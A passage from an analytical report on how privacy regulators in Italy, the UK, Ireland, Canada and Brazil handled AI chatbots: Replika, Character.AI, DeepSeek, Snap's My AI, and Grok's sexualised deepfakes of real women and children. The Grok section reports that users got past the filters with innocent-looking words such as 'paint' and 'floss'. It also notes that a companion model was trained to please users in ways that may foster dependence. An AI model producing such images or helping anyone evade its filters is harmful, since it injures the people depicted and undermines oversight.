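The companies' finances may also have mattered, since a fine must be proportionate. If the amounts reflected only the danger to children, the gap between the fines would be hard to defend, because Character.AI deliberately admitted older teenagers. Its age gate also let in a user who gave their age as 15, more than two years after the Garante's order against Replika had shown what the regulator expected.

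### Whether this is content regulation

A company in Luka's position could object that a data protection authority has no power to decide what a companion chatbot may say. The Garante described replies as unsuited to a child's "level of development and self-awareness". Film classification boards make this kind of judgement, but legislatures usually give them specific powers and criteria, and the GDPR contains nothing comparable. Luka did not respond to the Garante's charges, so it did not raise this objection with the regulator.

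The Garante can fairly answer that it did not declare any particular chatbot reply unlawful or order either company to rewrite one. It required them to know who their users were and to consider the risks, which data protection law plainly covers. The sixth condition for Replika, on flagging replies, came closest to regulating content, but it let users decide what was inappropriate.

The argument that the GDPR covers content is stronger for companion chatbots than for most media. Replika generated its replies from the conversation and could draw on a user's profile and interests, whereas a film is the same for everyone who watches it. The more a chatbot adapts its replies to information about the user, the harder it is to separate their content from the use of personal data.

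This reply is weak because it also implies that the decisions control very little. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the fines against Luka and OpenAI both rested on failings in legal basis, transparency and age checks. The two companies thus faced much the same charges, although talking to a simulated romantic partner carries very different risks from talking to a general-purpose assistant.

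### Adults who pass the check

In the Replika decision, the Garante referred several times to vulnerable people in general, not only to children. An age check cannot identify a vulnerable adult. A 40-year-old in a mental health crisis would pass even a perfect age check and would then depend on Luka's filters, which the Garante does not appear to have tested. Character.AI's 16- and 17-year-old users also depended on the company's filters for as long as they could chat, because they met its age limit.

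Emotional dependence is a particular risk with these products. Luka told the Garante that it refined its model using people's reactions to replies, such as "love", "funny" or "offensive", and their ratings of whether a conversation had left them happy, neutral or sad. It combined these with short extracts from the conversations, after removing names and other identifiers. A model trained this way learns to give replies that people enjoy, which may comfort a lonely user but may also make the chatbot harder to leave. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for this training, but the regulator did not consider the training's effect on users.

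Article 9 of the GDPR could also help adults, because it gives extra protection to data about health and sex life, which people are likely to discuss with a simulated therapist or lover. Luka argued that users who volunteer such details have given explicit consent. The Garante cited Article 9 in its February 2023 order but left it out of the formal charges, so it never ruled on this argument. If it rejected the argument, Luka would probably have to ask adults for explicit consent before using these details. Adults would then have a clearer choice, but the chatbot could still reply as before.

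The Garante has shown some interest in adults' emotional data elsewhere. In 2025 it warned an Italian start-up whose add-on for Slack and Teams estimated workers' stress from their chats, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025*. Workers chose whether to use the tool, which gave them personalised suggestions.

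## Action without a fine: DeepSeek, Snap's My AI and supervision in Ireland

The Garante's urgent orders led the makers of ChatGPT and Replika to change their products within months. Its fines came about two years after the orders, and a court has already annulled the larger one. Authorities can also act against AI companies without a fine. The Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The UK's ICO threatened to stop My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, and closed the case after Snap rewrote its impact assessment. Ireland's DPC mostly discusses AI products with companies before launch.

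### How Italy blocked DeepSeek

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its worldwide release, according to the Garante's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* reports that Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, analysed the service's terms and workings and complained to the Garante. On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, that run the service. It asked which personal data they collected and from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China, and how they trained the system. None of the questions listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority requested DeepSeek to provide information* (2025) concerned what the chatbot said to its users.

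The companies had 20 days to answer but replied the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could log in. A company outside the EU falls under the GDPR if it offers services to people there, so the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It called the order definitive, although it had acted urgently and had only just opened a full investigation.

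| GDPR provision | What the Garante found |
|---|---|
| Article 6, legal basis | The privacy policy did not give a legal basis for each use of data |
| Articles 12 to 14, informing people | The policy was only in English and incomplete |
| Chapter III, people's rights | The lack of information affected people's ability to use their rights |
| Article 27, EU representative | The companies had appointed nobody |
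| Article 31, cooperation with the authority | Their reply left the main questions unanswered |
| Article 32, security | They stored the data in China |

The Garante made no reasoned finding under Article 32 against OpenAI, Luka or Character Technologies. It did give reasons against DeepSeek, but only in one sentence. It noted from the privacy policy that the DeepSeek companies kept the data in China and concluded that this breached the GDPR's safeguards, Article 32 in particular. It did not say who in China might obtain the data, or what encryption or access controls the companies used.

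Under the CJEU's ruling in the Bulgarian case, a company has to prove that its security is appropriate. DeepSeek's makers had offered no proof, which supports the Garante's finding. But the ruling also requires courts to identify the concrete risks and judge the measures against them, and the Garante did neither. The Garante also did not allege a breach of the GDPR's separate rules on transferring data out of the EU. It may have thought they did not apply because users in Italy sent their data straight to the companies, with no European business exporting it.

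DeepSeek also had a more conventional security problem. According to a notice on its website, registration might be slow because of "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. The Garante quoted the notice when discussing whether people could still register. The attacks were a reason to ask whether anyone had accessed users' conversations, but the order contains no finding on this.

The Garante did not mention the model's behaviour in its order, and its findings would have been the same whether or not the model refused dangerous requests. The company could have met every objection without changing the model's replies, by translating and completing its privacy policy, appointing a representative, answering the Garante's questions and securing the data.

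The block also applied only to the companies' own service. DeepSeek's language model is open-source, so an Italian firm could run a copy that behaved in the same way on its own computers. The firm would fall outside the order, although it would have its own duties as a controller.

An order like this gives an authority leverage over a company that wants to return, as OpenAI did. DeepSeek's makers had said they did not want the Italian market, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. The ban served its purpose of stopping them from lawfully collecting data in Italy.

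### The assessment Snap wrote five times

Snap, the American company behind Snapchat, first considered adding generative AI in January 2023 and launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models, the following month. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sends OpenAI each question along with earlier questions, an indication of whether the user is aged 13 to 17, the user's city if Snapchat has access to their location, and Snap's own instructions to the model. If a question suggests the user might buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, with the user's age band and an identifier, and Microsoft supplies an advertisement for the reply.

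Until 19 April 2023 only paying subscribers could use My AI, and about 35.5% of its average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. The dates of Snap's impact assessments are close to those of the launch and the ICO's requests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | First assessment |
| 27 February 2023 | Launch for paying subscribers |
| 13 April 2023 | Second assessment |
| 19 April 2023 | Launch for all UK users |
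| 20 April 2023 | Snap and the ICO meet, at Snap's request |
| 19 May 2023 | Third assessment; the ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May 2023 | Fourth assessment, which Snap hands over the same day |
| 6 October 2023 | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November 2023 | Fifth assessment |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO closes the case |

The ICO had first asked for the assessment informally. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and offered instead to answer eight questions from an ICO blog post. After the formal demand, Snap supplied the earlier versions with parts blacked out, then provided complete copies on 5 June.

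In the preliminary notice, the ICO threatened to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the company had written a new assessment and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. Such an order would have worked much like a licence, which the GDPR does not otherwise require. In the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the Commissioner described a "worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users before launch.

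The ICO's provisional view was that Snap had not properly described what it did with the data or considered how generative AI changed this. It also thought Snap had not assessed the risks of marketing aimed at teenagers or explained why it removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential information with the chatbot.

Snap's fifth assessment covered these points in far more detail, including the particular risks to 13- to 17-year-olds and how far each safeguard would reduce them. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes this improvement to discussions between Snap and the ICO. The ICO concluded that it no longer had grounds for an enforcement notice.

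### A "high" risk recorded by mistake

In all four early versions of its assessment, Snap had marked the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted". Article 36 therefore seemed to require Snap to consult the ICO before launch, but it had not done so.

Snap said this was a clerical error. A senior executive stated in a signed witness statement that meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023 had settled on "medium", and that nobody noticed the wrong entry as staff carried it from one version to the next. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account, and that such an important error had survived four rounds of a process Snap had called rigorous. It still accepted the explanation, and so found no breach of Article 36.

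There is a case for that leniency, because the duty to consult exists so that a regulator hears about real dangers, and punishing a typing mistake would not protect teenagers. But the article refers to what the assessment *indicates*, and four assessments indicated a high risk. The ICO instead relied on what the company said it had believed. That belief rested on the company's analysis of the risks to teenagers and the safeguards against them, and the ICO had provisionally found both parts of that analysis inadequate.

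Snap would have had to postpone the launch if it had treated its own entry of "high" as correct, because the first assessment was three days old when My AI launched and a consultation can last eight weeks or more.

The ICO's decision covered only Articles 35 and 36, as things stood on 22 November 2023. It made no finding on whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. Snap said it checked each of the chatbot's replies against a list of terms and showed an error message if it found one, answered certain questions with vetted self-help material, and scanned the images that users sent. The ICO had to judge whether Snap's impact assessment identified these safeguards and explained their effect, which it could do without trying the chatbot. The Garante, by contrast, tested Replika's age gate and found gaps.

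ICO (2024) used the end of the case to warn companies to address the data protection risks of generative AI before releasing products. The warning was less forceful because My AI had been available to teenagers for almost nine months before its assessment satisfied the regulator, and Snap paid no penalty. Character Technologies, by contrast, paid a fine in Italy partly because it wrote its assessment late. The British decision has been more useful to other companies as guidance than as a warning, because it describes over dozens of pages what a good chatbot assessment contains. The lawyer Boardman, in *Snap My AI*, sees lessons in it for everyone who has to write one.

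### How Ireland supervises

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to see such assessments before a product launches. In its September 2026 review of its work on AI, the DPC describes supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which companies develop products in discussion with the regulator. Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads* adds that the supervision team works independently of the staff who handle complaints and inquiries.

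Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services, according to its own summary (Data Protection Commission, 2026), far more than any authority has fined. They included language models, recommender systems, facial recognition and AI agents, from companies such as Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. DeepSeek is also on the list, although it had told Italy that the GDPR did not apply to it. The summary does not include the outcome of the DPC's dealings with DeepSeek.

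AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and generative AI makes up 79% of that quarter, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. In 2025 the DPC recorded 1,222 supervision engagements of all kinds, 498 of them with multinational technology companies. Supervision is voluntary in law, but Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* notes that the DPC started 57% of those 498 engagements and the companies started the rest.

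Most engagements on AI ended with recommendations. Transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, for example that criminals who know a company uses AI to detect fraud may learn to evade it. The DPC replied that a company cannot make up for failing to inform people beforehand by explaining afterwards. It also objected to notices that were hard to find or covered features the person never used.

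The DPC claims significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Security is not among them, and the review has no chapter on it. The DPC did read companies' accounts of their technical and organisational measures, so it had the material to raise the subject. The review does have a chapter on automated decisions, the main issue in the Foodinho case, but it runs to about a page, compared with about seven on legal basis.

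Security problems mostly reach the Data Protection Commission (DPC) through breach notifications. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 6,521, half of them about correspondence sent to the wrong person. Of the three new inquiries the report lists for that year, the one about security concerned children's health records at a Dublin hospital, and the one about AI concerned training data. The DPC's supervision team appears to have concentrated on what data go into AI systems and what companies tell people about it. It has reported less work on whether an outsider can manipulate a system into revealing data or doing something harmful.

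### Meta's pause and the case against X

The best-known result of this method came in June 2024, when Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models and anonymity. According to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, this was the first time the DPC had requested an EDPB opinion.

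Meta resumed its plan in May 2025 after revising it. In his article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Christakis lists the changes as clearer notices, better ways to object, the removal of identifying details from the data, and filters on the models' outputs. The filters matter most for oversight of model behaviour, and none of the Garante's nine conditions for ChatGPT required them. They work on every reply, but they were one of several safeguards for personal data and not a general check on the models' outputs.

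X, formerly Twitter, also cooperated at first. While developing its chatbot Grok, it gave the DPC an impact assessment and a written argument that its legitimate interests justified training on users' public posts, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*. In August 2024 the DPC nevertheless applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop the training, using a power in Ireland's Data Protection Act for the first time. A court can act much faster than a lead authority, which normally has to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned and let them object.

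X agreed to permanently stop using those posts, and the case ended in September 2024 without a judgment on whether the training had been lawful. In the second quarter of 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI.

### What engagement achieves, and who can check it

Christakis sees these episodes as proof that authorities can reshape how AI companies operate in Europe without imposing a fine. The approach also suits the DPC's limited resources. In 2025 it had €29 million in funding for all its work, ended the year with 295 staff, and concluded four large-scale inquiries. It could not have run a full inquiry into each of 180 products. Early talks also reach a product while the company can still change it cheaply. A company that has already changed its product has nothing left to challenge in court, whereas OpenAI challenged its fine.

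Engagement with the DPC is only partly voluntary, because companies negotiate knowing what may happen if they refuse. Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, called its powers quite broad in an interview reported in Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*, and said that companies that skip proper checks on a new product risk having to change it. The DPC showed in its case against X that it would use those powers. The threat is weaker for a company with little to lose in Europe, as DeepSeek's makers claimed to be in January 2025.

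Confidentiality is a more serious problem. The DPC has published totals and the names of companies it dealt with, but for most of the 180 products, readers cannot tell what it recommended or whether the company followed the recommendation. The DPC's December 2026 statement on private messages did not even name the companies. Outsiders know about Snap's "high" entries only because the ICO published its reasoning. Meta's pause is good evidence for engagement because anyone could see the company stop and later resume with a different plan. For most of the other products, the evidence of improvement is the regulator's own account of its work.

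Christakis himself distinguishes between improving one company's practices and making a formal decision that clarifies the rules for the whole market, and he finds the record on formal decisions thin. A rival of Meta cannot tell whether the law requires output filters or whether they were merely enough to satisfy the DPC. The EDPB's opinion, which came out of the Meta talks, applies to everyone but sets no clear threshold.

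A private agreement also covers only what the two sides discussed. X's 2024 undertaking concerned the posts used to train Grok. It did not limit what the chatbot could produce, and Grok later generated sexualised images of real people.

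## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by the American company xAI. People can use it through its own website and app or inside the social network X, which belongs to the same group. In the last days of 2025, users began using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, many of them in public threads on X. The authorities that took up the matter could hardly avoid considering whether the controls on the model's output were good enough, a question most earlier cases had not addressed.

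In June 2026 Philippe Dufresne, who heads Canada's federal data protection authority as Privacy Commissioner, concluded that the measures taken to prevent Grok from making sexualised images of real people were not appropriate. The British, Irish and Brazilian data protection authorities also opened cases about the images.

### From a new image tool to a scandal

The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which covers both xAI and X Corp., the operator of the social network. Grok came in three versions. X offered a chatbot inside its platform, and xAI ran a separate website and app, known as Standalone Grok, as well as an X account, @Grok, which replied to users who addressed it in a thread. Anything @Grok produced in a public thread was public by default,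 whereas other people could see images from the other two versions only if the user shared a link.

xAI let @Grok generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July 2025 it brought out Grok Imagine, an improved model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. Grok Imagine included a "spicy mode" for sexualised content, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026).

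On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it back on X. Over the following days, users began producing sexualised versions of other people's photographs. The companies described these users as "adversarial users" who got past the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

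X and xAI said that they learned of the images on 28 December and began investigating that day. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, estimated to be aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. On 8 January 2026 xAI blocked such requests to @Grok, and on 14 January it extended the block to the other versions. Indonesia and Malaysia banned the chatbot. Dufresne opened his investigation on 15 January.

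### How many images

Estimates of the scale vary with who was counting and what they counted. The Commissioner collected the following figures.

| Who counted | What they covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | Worldwide, 29 December to 8 January | About 1.8 million sexualised images, over 6,000 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit | Worldwide, 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, over 23,000 of them of children |
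| AI Forensics, a non-profit | A sample of over 20,000 Grok images, 25 December to 1 January | Over half showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| X Corp. | Reports from users in Canada, up to 6 March | 126 posts removed |

The Center's estimate is about 11,000 images an hour, nearly twice the rate in the news reports. AI Forensics counted images showing minimal clothing, a wider category than sexually explicit images. X's figure is the smallest because it covers only posts that users in one country reported and that X then removed as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, so it is a poor measure of what Grok produced worldwide.

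xAI could not give a comparable figure for Standalone Grok because it had no reliable method of producing one. That is a serious gap for a company that also says its safeguards work, since it cannot show a fall in something it does not measure.

The Commissioner took no position on the exact number of images, but he concluded that they existed, because public data pointed to them and the companies did not deny it. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the group, denied being aware that Grok had produced "any naked underage images". His denial does not cover sexualised images of children who are not naked, which the estimates include.

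### Why an invented image is personal information

Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs how private companies handle personal information in their commercial activities. It defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual".

The Commissioner said that a deepfake is personal data even though the model invents the body in it. The image appears to be about a specific person, and information about a person remains theirs even when it is wrong. This is orthodox data protection law. A credit file listing a debt that the customer never owed is still the customer's personal data, and Italy's Garante had treated the invented rating that Glovo attached to every rider as personal data too.

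The finding also does not depend on whether the model itself contains personal data, which is a difficult question in cases of memorisation. When a user uploads a photograph to edit, the upload and the output show the same recognisable person, so even a model that passed every extraction test would be processing personal data. What the model learned in training matters more when a user asks for a picture of a celebrity by name.

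### Whether the users or the companies did it

The companies' main defence was that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. argued that the user who instructs @Grok initiates and determines any use of personal information. xAI argued that the law should treat the person who typed the prompt as having collected, used or disclosed the information. Both also argued that they did not need consent under PIPEDA because people used the tools for personal and artistic purposes.

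The companies have held to this view. In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user over sexual deepfakes of minors. *xAI de Musk processa usuário do Grok por criar 'deepfakes' sexuais* (Souza, 2026) describes this as a pioneering case of an AI company suing a user for misuse. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which has owned both companies since February 2026, under their consumer protection laws. According to Folha de S.Paulo, the company says that users had broken its terms of service.

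The Commissioner rejected the defence. PIPEDA applies to companies that handle personal information commercially. Both companies stated in their privacy policies that they collected what users submitted or posted, and xAI's policy expressly covered images in prompts and Grok's outputs. Users supplied the prompts, but the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of their business, so they were accountable for what it generated.

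The companies' argument is partly reasonable, since someone who asks a chatbot to undress a classmate is plainly at fault. But xAI was more involved than the maker of a paint program, whom few people would blame for every forgery its customers produce. A paint program normally runs on the customer's own computer, and its maker never receives the picture. Grok received the photograph, altered it and, through @Grok, published the result from an account that xAI operated. xAI told the Commissioner that @Grok was in many ways like any other user account on X. If so, it is hard to see how the person who typed the prompt was the only one who disclosed the image.

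The same reasoning would probably not apply to a developer that publishes an image model for people to download and run at home, because the developer does not collect anyone's photographs. Under the GDPR, an authority would have to determine who decides why and how the system processes the picture, and could find that the user and the company are both controllers.

### Consent and purpose instead of safeguards

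PIPEDA requires knowledge and consent for the collection, use and disclosure of personal information. Under the Commissioner's guidelines, consent must generally be express if the information is sensitive, if the use goes beyond what people would reasonably expect, or if it creates a real risk of significant harm. He found that sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions. People who post a holiday photograph do not expect a stranger to sexualise it, and some of the people depicted may not have posted the photograph themselves. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent from the people depicted, so he found a breach.

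The Commissioner conceded that such a process might be impractical on a general-purpose social network or a freely accessible chatbot, but said the companies had chosen how to build their business and could not rely on difficulties they had created. If a company cannot verify consent, its only safe course is to ensure that the system never produces these images.

He also applied section 5(3), which limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate. He considered how sensitive the information was, whether the companies had a genuine business interest, whether they could have achieved the same purpose less intrusively at a comparable cost, and whether the harm was proportionate to the benefit. He accepted that X and xAI had a genuine interest in offering an image tool, but did not think this interest extended to one that allowed sexualised deepfakes without consent.

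This is the most contestable part of his reasoning. Both companies said they had never intended to generate such images, and a purpose is ordinarily something somebody wants to achieve. The Commissioner instead examined the purpose of providing a service that was "capable of" generating them. Nearly any powerful image model is capable of that, so if capability were enough, hardly anyone could lawfully offer one. He avoided this result by also weighing safeguards, reasoning that with robust ones in place before launch, the companies could probably have prevented the harm and still given users an image editor. Read this way, section 5(3) allows a regulator to judge how a product behaves and what its makers did in advance about that behaviour.

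PIPEDA also has a safeguards principle, the closest Canadian equivalent of Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the sensitivity of the information. The Commissioner did not allege a breach of it or explain why not. The most likely reason is that the principle mainly protects information that a company holds against loss, theft and unauthorised access or use. Many of the photographs were already public, and nobody had to break into a database to obtain the altered versions.

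If the companies had been charged under the safeguards principle, they could also have argued that their filters were appropriate and that determined people had defeated them. That argument is no defence to the lack of consent, because the people in the images had not consented, however good the filters were. It is relevant under section 5(3), where the Commissioner treated the weakness of the filters as one reason the harm outweighed the benefit.

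### The risk that xAI rated as low

Both companies had written impact assessments. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the image model that xAI introduced in December 2024. It did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, eight months after that model launched and more than two months after the scandal began. The new version mentioned an "Incident Response Protocol" but did not explain what it involved. In that version, X Corp. cited the events of December 2025 as evidence that the protocol was effective, but the Commissioner disagreed.

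xAI had assessed Grok as a whole but not the @Grok account. It considered a separate assessment unnecessary because the account involved no new processing of data and only gave users another way to reach existing functions. The Commissioner agreed that the processing was not new, but pointed out that @Grok showed its images to everyone with access to the thread. Most of the reported harm came through @Grok, so the same model was more dangerous in one place than in another.

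xAI had seen part of the danger. It wrote in its assessment that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its other safeguards, it relied on limiting the number of queries from people who had not logged in, on the theory that bad actors would then need an account, which xAI could ban. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It did not consider what would happen if a large number of users tried it at once.

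An assessment like xAI's would not have triggered a consultation under Article 36 of the GDPR. It could still count against the company later, because the company had written down the kind of misuse that occurred, which would help an authority that has to show negligence.

### What X and xAI changed

Before December 2025, xAI filtered prompts and outputs. It used classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, to look for words such as "child", and it used lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child abuse images. A word filter can miss a request phrased differently, and a hash list doesn't cover newly generated images because it includes only images that somebody has already found.

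The companies then added the following measures.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| From 28 December 2025 | X started its crisis protocol, and both companies began "sweeps" for prohibited images and took action against the users generating them |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocked requests to @Grok for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited image generation through @Grok to paying X subscribers |
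| 14 January | xAI applied the block to Grok on X and Standalone Grok, for paying users too |
| 16 and 22 January | X issued stricter internal guidelines on unwanted sexual content |
| By June | xAI improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of images of minors, stopped non-paying users of Standalone Grok from using its Imagine tab, and began searching social media for prohibited content |

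X also suspended accounts and, where relevant, reported users to the police. xAI refined its classifiers and began testing a system that considers the context of a prompt.

In March 2026 X Corp. told the Commissioner that these steps had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. He was not persuaded, because X had not given the starting number of violations and users could still generate and share sexualised deepfakes. xAI gave no figures for Standalone Grok. He also considered the main technical block too slow, since it came more than ten days after the crisis protocol began. The companies wrote that their later measures "will improve" detection and that xAI aimed to get better over time, but he regarded these statements as promises rather than proof.

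One piece of outside evidence was more favourable to the companies than their own figure. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the images it sampled around the end of December, but in close to 10% of those it sampled on 13 and 14 January, a fall of roughly four fifths. The Commissioner cited this evidence when describing the scale of the problem but did not discuss it when he judged the safeguards.

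VCPost (2026) reported that Reuters found Grok still producing inappropriate images on request after X imposed its curbs. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Those images may have been old, so that report is better evidence of poor removal than of poor filtering.

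### Recommendations that the companies could refuse

The Commissioner made five recommendations:

1. suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies could demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes;
2. set up, within six months, a formal process for anticipating other privacy problems with image tools and novel products;
3. give his office an annual audit of the safeguards by a qualified independent third party, with statistics on their effectiveness, until the problem was fully resolved;
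4. show within six months that they regularly looked for deepfakes that had got past the safeguards, and did not wait for an incident;
5. report within three months on plans for clearer warnings to users and for more audits, impact assessments and evaluations before release.

X and xAI disagreed with his conclusions. They said that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had no place on their platforms, that they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent them, and that they acted immediately when they learned of any. They considered a suspension unwarranted given the measures already in place. They accepted the other recommendations, but maintained that they already had formal processes for anticipating privacy problems. They also offered quarterly reports with statistics and supporting evidence.

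The companies had plausible reasons for refusing a suspension. It would have taken a lawful tool away from every user, after they had already tightened their filters and restricted free access. They had also agreed to independent audits, which the Garante had not asked of the makers of ChatGPT or Replika. The Commissioner welcomed the safeguards, but found that the companies had not shown they were effective "in fully mitigating this issue". He therefore recorded the complaint as well-founded and not resolved.

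Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had few other options because current law gives him no power to issue orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He has asked for the power to issue orders and impose financial penalties, and for a legal duty to assess high-risk activities in advance. The day before he published his findings, the government introduced a bill with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbot services.

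Despite his lack of powers, he finished in less than five months. He covered both companies in a single report because he considered the matter pressing. The companies' six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026, if they received the report on the day he published it.

### The cases in Britain, Ireland and Brazil

Authorities that can fine X have moved more slowly. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

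| Country | Authority and target | Issues | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Privacy Commissioner; X and xAI | Consent and appropriate purpose | Breach found on 11 June; monitoring continues |
| United Kingdom | ICO; X and xAI | Lawfulness, fairness, transparency and safeguards | Investigation opened on 3 February; no outcome announced |
| Ireland | DPC; X | GDPR Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | Inquiry announced on 17 February; no outcome announced |
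| Brazil | Data protection authority, prosecutors and consumer secretariat; X | Failure to stop sexualised images | X's measures found insufficient on 11 February; wider checks on AI platforms in November |

The British investigation comes closest to directly examining the model's safeguards. The ICO (2026) said it would examine whether "appropriate safeguards were built into Grok's design and deployment" to prevent harmful manipulated images. It planned to analyse the companies' technical design choices as well as their legal grounds for using the data. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When it opened the case, the ICO said it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of an infringement.

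The ICO can also investigate uses of Grok that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, cannot. Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which deals mainly with what users share with one another. Ofcom (2026) explained that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. It therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Standalone Grok. The law firm Macfarlanes said the ICO's investigation was arguably more straightforward than Ofcom's because its legal questions are not new.

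According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some unverified accounts could still see age-restricted pornography on X, and X corrected this. In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to focus on illegal content, setting aside for now X's duties to protect children from harmful content. It aims to publish an update before the end of the year.

A British court may also have to consider Grok's safeguards. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). She alleges that Grok generated sexualised images and an abusive video of her, and she wants xAI to delete the images (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026). A judge who granted such an order would have to say what the safeguards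 must achieve, which no regulator has yet done.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X complies with the data protection principles, the rules on legal basis, and the duties to protect data by design and to assess impact. It did not name Article 32. The inquiry is separate from the one the Commission opened in 2025 into training on Europeans' data, and from its dealings with X over the agent Grok Bot. It covers Grok's functions within the X platform, so it appears to exclude images made with the standalone app.

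The design duty fits the case well because the question is whether X built in effective protection for the people in the photographs. The maximum fine has probably grown, since it depends on the turnover of an economic unit that now seems to include SpaceX.

The European Commission has been investigating the images since 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has.

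Brazilian authorities combined several laws from the start. One complaint, summarised in a technical note by the data protection authority (ANPD) on gov.br, alleged that Grok edited other people's pictures without effective checks on consent, age or purpose. On 20 January the ANPD, the federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat issued X a joint recommendation that built on the ANPD's technical assessment, according to CADE Project's *Brazilian authorities issue joint recommendation to X over Grok AI*. They asked X to stop generating such content immediately, and gave it 30 days to set up procedures for finding and removing existing images and to remove the accounts behind them.

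After X reported back, the three bodies concluded on 11 February that its measures were insufficient. They found that the company had not provided evidence, and they imposed further obligations on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*. By late November the ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking AI platforms' safety mechanisms as reports of child sexual exploitation rose, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

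### What would prove that a filter works

The Canadian and Brazilian authorities both faulted the companies for a lack of proof. The GDPR also puts the burden of proof on the company, so a European authority could likewise find against a company that offers no evidence, without testing the product. Deciding that a filter is good enough is harder, because the authority needs to know what good evidence looks like.

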